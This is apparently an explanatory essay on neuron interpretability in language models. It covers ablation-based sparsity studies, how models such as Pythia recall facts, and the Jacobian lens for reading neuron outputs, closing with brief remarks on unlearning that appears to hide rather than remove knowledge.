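The simulations recovered 73% of the ceiling. If an ablation did 10 units of damage and the ceiling were 8, the simulation would repair 5.84 units, or 58% of the damage. The share of the ceiling is the right measure of how well the simulator works, but not of how much of the neuron's effect anyone has explained.

A recovery of 73% also doesn't require exact predictions. For small errors, the damage grows roughly with the square of the error, so a simulation that gave half the true activation on every token would leave a quarter of the damage and recover 75%. Predicting which tokens activate the neuron matters more here than predicting how strongly. This still requires much more information than a list of top passages provides, because the simulator has to work token by token and a wrong prediction can add damage.

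The test covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues say that the stronger an activation is, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. Testing only strong activations is reasonable if weak ones matter as little as the zeroing experiment suggests. The case for reading neurons therefore depends heavily on that experiment, and the main technical objection is to it.

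### Larger models need a smaller share but more neurons

Later in November, inneratom-ai published a study of 23 open models, 17 of them dense. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In all four dense families, larger models had to keep a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
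|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The falling share means that the average neuron is strongly active on less of the text in a larger model, which supports Cammarata. But someone who wanted to read every neuron behind a single prediction would have to read 20 times as many.

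Part of the increase could come from the 2.9% limit itself. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so the limit allows them a smaller absolute rise in loss. A model with a loss of 3.0 is allowed a rise of 0.087, while one with a loss of 2.0 is allowed only 0.058. Larger models may need to keep more neurons for that reason alone.

These counts are also much larger than the roughly 200 neurons in the subject–verb agreement circuit, but the two experiments have different requirements. The circuit only has to choose between two forms of a verb, with every other neuron held at its average. The zeroing experiment sets the other neurons to zero instead, and the ones it keeps must preserve nearly the whole distribution over next tokens. They therefore include neurons that provide grammar, topic, formatting and any constant offsets that later layers rely on, even if those neurons have little to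 do with the word in question.

### The shared expert and the router

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, in addition to the experts the router picks. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. By inneratom-ai's calculation, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons once the shared expert is included. With all the active neurons ranked together, 12% were enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

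Twelve per cent is still a small share, so the omission doesn't overturn the result, but it matters disproportionately for generic neurons. The published sparsity figure covers every part of the MLP layer except the expert that processes every token, which is a natural place for functions that all text requires. If a model puts its broadly active neurons there, the other experts will look more readable than the layer as a whole.

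Routing could also make neurons look selective, as inneratom-ai found in two other models, where ordinary clustering of the tokens did nearly as well as the router. But in normal use an expert's neuron receives only the tokens the router sends it, so if it is easy to read on those tokens, it is easy to read in practice. This conclusion may not carry over to dense models, where nothing sorts the tokens first. Gemma's 21.5% is a reason for caution, although Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look about equally clean when he counts jobs.

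How often a neuron fires and how many jobs it has are separate properties. A neuron could be strongly active on a fifth of all tokens and have one job, such as tracking whether a quotation is still open. Another could fire on one token in a million and respond half the time to chess and half to plumbing. The 23-model study tests how many neurons a prediction needs, so it can't confirm or refute the claim about main jobs. inneratom-ai have asked Goodfire's researchers to point out any mistakes and plan to test the 90% estimate in a labelling study. They also credit Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful, so they don't dispute that neurons are useful.

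### Whether unusual prompts would change the picture

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises an older problem: the descriptions may hold only for the kind of text the researchers used. The post praises Goodfire's work but asks what their dataset contains. One reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and that behaviour may depend on prompts unlike anything in an ordinary corpus.

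A neuron's rare functions are easy to miss even in a very large corpus. Suppose a neuron has a second function that makes it fire strongly on one token in 100,000. A corpus of 10 billion tokens would contain 100,000 examples. But the top 3% of the neuron's activations would cover 300 million tokens, and a random sample of 1,000 of these would have a 72% chance of including none of the examples. An agent would probably identify only the main function and give the neuron a good score. Its description would be right for most text but useless for text that triggers the second function.

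testingthewaters suggests several kinds of text for a stricter test:

- made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- random words and phrases strung together
- "glitch" tokens and other sequences that trigger strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise late in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

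Random words would be especially informative about generic neurons because such text has no topic and little syntax, but every token still has a position. A neuron that stays equally active on random words is probably not responding to clauses or subject matter. If it stops activating, position alone can't explain its activity on ordinary text. The same prompts would also test whether the weak activations are as dispensable on strange text as they seem to be on ordinary text.

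The post adds the useful standard that an explanation of a model's behaviour should be more informative than reading the prompt. Learning that a Colorado neuron is active adds very little when the passage is about Denver, but could reveal something about what the model has inferred when the passage never mentions the state. Accuracy against random text mostly rewards cases like the Denver one.

### Describing neurons and understanding a model

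Other researchers doubted that the findings change much even if they are right. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings.

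Hilton's number and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. A short description of every neuron would not explain how the neurons interact. There are about 205 million possible connections between two layers of 14,336 neurons each, and a behaviour may depend on many layers as well as on attention. Cammarata is trying to automate the study of these interactions too. His team used AI agents to examine as many as 100,000 graphs of how neurons contribute to an output, DeepTech深科技 reports, and he expects each neuron they explain to make its neighbours easier to understand.

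According to *Media Monitor*, he also acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. This is a serious gap, because a reader could not work out the sum from descriptions of the 28 addition neurons read one at a time, even if every description were correct.

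## How facts are recalled through many neurons

The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B follow a rule that works for any pair of numbers, but most facts don't follow a rule. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone guess that George Brett plays baseball, so a model has to store these and many other facts separately. If models store some knowledge in a form that nobody can read from single neurons, that knowledge probably includes facts like these.

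### Athletes and their sports

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used prompts like "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. The model gave the right sport a probability above 50% for each player.

The Google DeepMind team first reduced the model to three steps:

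1. Attention in the first two layers brings the parts of the name together at its last token.
2. The next five MLP layers look up the athlete.
3. Attention heads further on, mainly one in layer 16, carry the sport from the name to the end of the prompt.

This reduced circuit still got the sport right for about 85% of the athletes. The second step is the hard one, because the model has to respond to the combination of first and last names. If the lookup were linear, the basketball scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The model couldn't give the two real players high scores without also giving a high score to at least one of the invented ones.

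The team tested three predictions of the simplest explanation, and all three failed. In this explanation, some neurons each detect a full name and output everything the model has stored about that person. Each athlete could have several such neurons, and athletes could share them.

If this hypothesis were right, the neurons that recognise Michael Jordan should matter for every fact about him. The researchers picked nine facts, including his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*, and mean-ablated each neuron in the five layers individually. Mostly different neurons mattered for different facts. The neurons' effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the years of his NBA draft and of an Olympics.

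The five layers should also work independently of one another, but cutting the connections between them harmed the model's predictions. Finally, the neurons that pass the sport on to the attention heads should combine the names themselves. The team measured how much a neuron responds to the combination:

excess = a(Michael Jordan) − a(other Jordans) − a(other Michaels) + a(neither name)

Here a is the neuron's average activation. If the four values are 5, 2, 1.5 and 1, the excess is 5 − 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. A neuron that simply adds up evidence from the two names has an excess of zero. For the median neuron, about 23% of the excess arose in its own nonlinearity. The rest was already in its input, so most of the combining happened in earlier neurons.

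A second explanation was that the early layers turn each name into an arbitrary code that doesn't resemble the codes for similar names, and later layers use the code to look up the sport. The neurons that produce such codes would have no readable meaning. The strict version of this explanation failed too, because a linear probe could read the sport more and more accurately throughout the layers that should have held only arbitrary codes. But most of the layers went 60 to 70% of the way towards destroying the simple additive structure of the names, so the explanation may be partly right.

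One neuron in the middle of this process, neuron 6045 in layer 5, was fairly easy to interpret. It is more active on a random baseball player than on a random other athlete 89% of the time. Mean ablation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and zero ablation raised it to 0.559. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 85%, 75% and 57% for the right answer, so the neuron matters, but the model can often answer correctly without it.

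On Wikipedia, the neuron also fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that the neuron might respond to things that aren't American football. That would fit "goalkeeping" and the neuron's effect on the output, where it promotes baseball and suppresses football, but it doesn't explain "External Links".

The team stopped after about six or seven months of full-time work. They recommended treating the early MLP layers as a table that turns a name into a vector, and studying how later layers use that vector. Their failure is evidence that the lookup is hard to interpret, but not strong evidence that it is impossible to interpret. The five layers have about 51,000 neurons and the team had only 1,500 facts, so many different explanations would fit the data. Ablating neurons one at a time can also miss neurons that compensate for one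 another, such as those in the group for the word after "an".

### Facts as sums of partial answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied what happens after the lookup, mostly in the same model. On a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found several parts of the model that each promote the right answer for a different reason. Some attention heads read facts about the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy, regardless of the question. Others respond to the word "country" and promote many countries, and a third group does both. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

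The right answer wins because it is the only one that all of them promote. These invented logits leave out the third group of heads:

| | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the subject | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Heads that read "country" | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Probability | 82% | 11% | 7% |

The heads that read the subject would give Italy and Rome 47% each on their own. The other two parts together would give Italy and Spain 48% each.

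A neuron that promotes countries would be active on questions about the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal. Someone looking for the neuron that stores the Colosseum's location would find it near the top of the list and might dismiss it as generic, like the neurons that recurred when Balogh looked for knowledge neurons. But its role is easy to describe, and without something like it the model could answer "Rome" when asked for a country.

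Chughtai and colleagues measured only direct effects on the logits at the last token of the prompt. Neurons that look up facts about the Colosseum would do so earlier, at the tokens of its name, so the result doesn't rule out that MLP neurons store facts about particular subjects. In late 2025, it was still unclear how trained models store facts. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) built MLPs that hold chosen facts instead of searching for facts in existing ones.

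### The J-lens

Shone and Dunlap returned to the problem in November 2026, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. To read a neuron's output vector, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which researchers at Anthropic had introduced a few months earlier in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

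An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the matrix that produces the logits, as though the remaining layers did nothing. ROTATE scores tokens in the same way. This works well near the end of the model, but often gives gibberish earlier on, because later layers transform the vector before it reaches the output. The J-lens first applies a matrix that approximates what those layers do on average:

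J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final(t′) is the stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that shows how much each entry of the final stream changes when one entry of the earlier stream changes slightly. The researchers averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts and many pairs of tokens.

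For a neuron with output vector w, and leaving normalisation aside, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W_U J_ℓ w

The matrix W_U produces the logits. The neuron tends to make the highest-scoring tokens more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency from an effect that depends on the prompt. Suppose a small push along w changes the logit of "John" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 in three prompts, and the logit of "the" by 0.5, −0.6 and 0.1. The averages are 0.2 and 0, so the lens lists "John" and not "the", although the logit of "the" changed more in two of the three prompts.

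Experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 support these readings. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped the J-lens direction for its choice with that of another item. The new item was among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the main claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a small test in which the J-lens did worse than the logit lens. That test used at most 150 pieces of text to compute the averages. The method may need a larger model or more text.

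### One output for unrelated topics

A neuron's output can be easier to interpret than its input. For example, the "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on prompts about a password-cracking tool and on prompts about the fourth Gospel, and the answer in both cases is "John".

The sign of this neuron's activation matters because the neuron adds −w, not w. Negating a vector flips the sign of all its J-lens scores, so the tokens at the bottom of the list for w are at the top of the list for −w. A researcher who looked only at the top of the list for w would miss "John".

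Shone and Dunlap rarely saw a neuron add two unrelated concepts at once (about 1% of cases or fewer). This is evidence about the output vectors because each neuron has only one. If a vector pointed partly towards "John" and partly towards "bicycle", the neuron would push towards both every time it fired strongly at that pole. The neuron could separate them only if they were at opposite poles or if later layers used different parts of the vector in different contexts.

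The result is good evidence against neurons that write a mixture of two or three concepts. It is less informative about neurons that write a mixture of hundreds. Suppose an output vector is an equal mixture of unrelated concepts whose directions are at right angles:

| Concepts in the mixture | Cosine similarity with each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 0.07 |

Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. If token directions were random, the token that best matches a meaningless vector would also have a similarity of about 0.07 to it. A neuron shared by 200 concepts would therefore seem to have no clear output, rather than two unrelated ones. The 1% figure is evidence against extensive sharing only if most neurons have an output that people can interpret.

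### Whether one word is one concept

A neuron in layer 28 of a 32-layer model may well promote a particular next word regardless of what that word refers to. This would explain why the same neuron responds to text about a password cracker and text about an evangelist, since "John" fits as the next word in both. "Promotes 'John'" would then be an accurate description of what the neuron does.

In other cases, two unrelated outputs could share a word. A neuron might promote "bank" in both the river and the money sense, and its J-lens list would look the same as if it promoted only one. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, lists ambiguous words among the lens's weaknesses, along with word fragments and concepts that take more than one token. A count of unrelated outputs could therefore be too low, or too high if a judge failed to see what the listed words had in common.

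One could test the "John" neuron by asking the question about the Gospel in French or Spanish, where the answer is "Jean" or "Juan". If the neuron promotes the apostle, it should still make the right name more likely, but if it promotes an English word, it should stay inactive or make the wrong name more likely.

Many neurons do things that a list of words can't describe. Entropy neurons, for example, regulate the model's confidence, and a neuron that tracks position may write information that only attention heads use. The J-lens might give either of them a list of meaningless tokens. A list could also be unclear because the neuron serves hundreds of concepts, or because it is in about the first third of the model's layers, where J-lens readings are noisy. The list alone can't show which explanation is right, so a neuron with no clear output isn't necessarily polysemantic or uninformative.

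The lens can describe only a small part of the stream. In Claude models, a few J-lens directions at a time accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the stream's activations. That part has a large influence on what the model can report, but the rest matters too. In an experiment described in *J-Space*, researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the J-lens direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez", but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. If neurons help the model continue in Spanish through directions the lens can't describe, a J-lens reading would describe only part of what those neurons do.

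There is some evidence that when neurons can be interpreted, the interpretations are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their top passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, then used the neurons' output vectors to steer models. These vectors worked about as well as vectors that other methods learned by training. The same neurons were less effective at detecting harmful text, usually doing worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

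### The same direction in different layers

When many neurons support a fact, they are usually spread across several layers. To add up their contributions, a researcher needs to know whether a vector means the same thing in layer 12 as in layer 28. Earlier work suggested it might not, because representations seemed to change from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

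The design of the residual stream makes this plausible. A vector written in layer 12 is still part of the stream in layer 28, unless something cancels it. Suppose neurons in layers 12 and 20 both promote "John", and the output of an attention head in layer 24 depends on whether they have fired. If both neurons write in the same direction, the head can read them with a single set of weights, rather than having to read a separate direction for each.

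This finding is in some tension with the reason for using the J-lens. If vectors kept exactly the same meaning in every layer, the logit lens would work just as well. The Anthropic researchers found that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but differ earlier. The vectors' meanings may therefore be less stable in early layers, where the DeepMind team located the lookup of athletes.

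### Distributed but readable

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

A fact is "distributed" if many neurons support it, and "unreadable" if no one can tell what each neuron contributes. Two invented models show that one can occur without the other. Each uses 400 neurons, with output vectors of length 1, to answer "John" to the question about the fourth Gospel.

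| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What each neuron writes | "John", or a related word such as "apostle" or "Bible" | A vector that looks random |
| Similarity of each output vector to "John" | High for many of them | 0.05 |
| Similarity of the sum to "John" | High | 0.71 |

In model B, the 400 neurons' small components towards "John" add up to 20, while their components in other directions partly cancel, leaving a vector that is also about 20 long. The sum points clearly towards "John", but the J-lens would probably rank other words above "John" for every individual neuron. Removing a few neurons would do little harm in either model. Reading the neurons' outputs can therefore distinguish the models, but only counting how many neurons must be removed to break the fact can't. The finding suggests that facts in real models are more like those in model A.

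The number of neurons it takes to change an answer also depends on how confident the model is. If "John" leads the next candidate by 5 logits and each neuron adds 0.6 to that lead, a researcher has to remove nine neurons, but only two if the lead is 1 logit. In the DeepMind team's ablations, loss and KL divergence likewise changed much more than accuracy did. A high count therefore shows that no single neuron decides the answer, but it doesn't measure how widely the fact is spread across neurons.

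We should also expect the most influential neurons to have related outputs, because among hundreds of thousands of neurons, those with the largest effect on "John" tend to be those whose output vectors point most directly towards it. A fact could depend on a few dozen neurons that are easy to interpret and many others, with smaller effects, that are not. A search that began with the largest effects would find the interpretable neurons first.

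A more serious gap is that a neuron writing "John" in layer 28 shows that the model has found the answer, but not how it got from the fourth Gospel to John. Similarly, the DeepMind team could read the sport once the model had looked it up, but couldn't explain the lookup, which took place in early layers, where J-lens readings are usually poor.

Better lenses may narrow this gap. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) applies RelP's simplifications when computing the average derivative. On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens shows "basketball" on the token "Jordan" by layer 4, whereas the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 20. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a further version that discards the groups of activations that give poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more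 reliably than either earlier lens. These lenses can detect an answer in earlier layers, but researchers would still have to trace that answer back to the neurons that combined "Michael" with "Jordan".

If several groups of neurons can produce the same fact, removing one group won't necessarily remove the fact. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that gives the wrong answer after such training may therefore still have most of the neurons that supported the right one.
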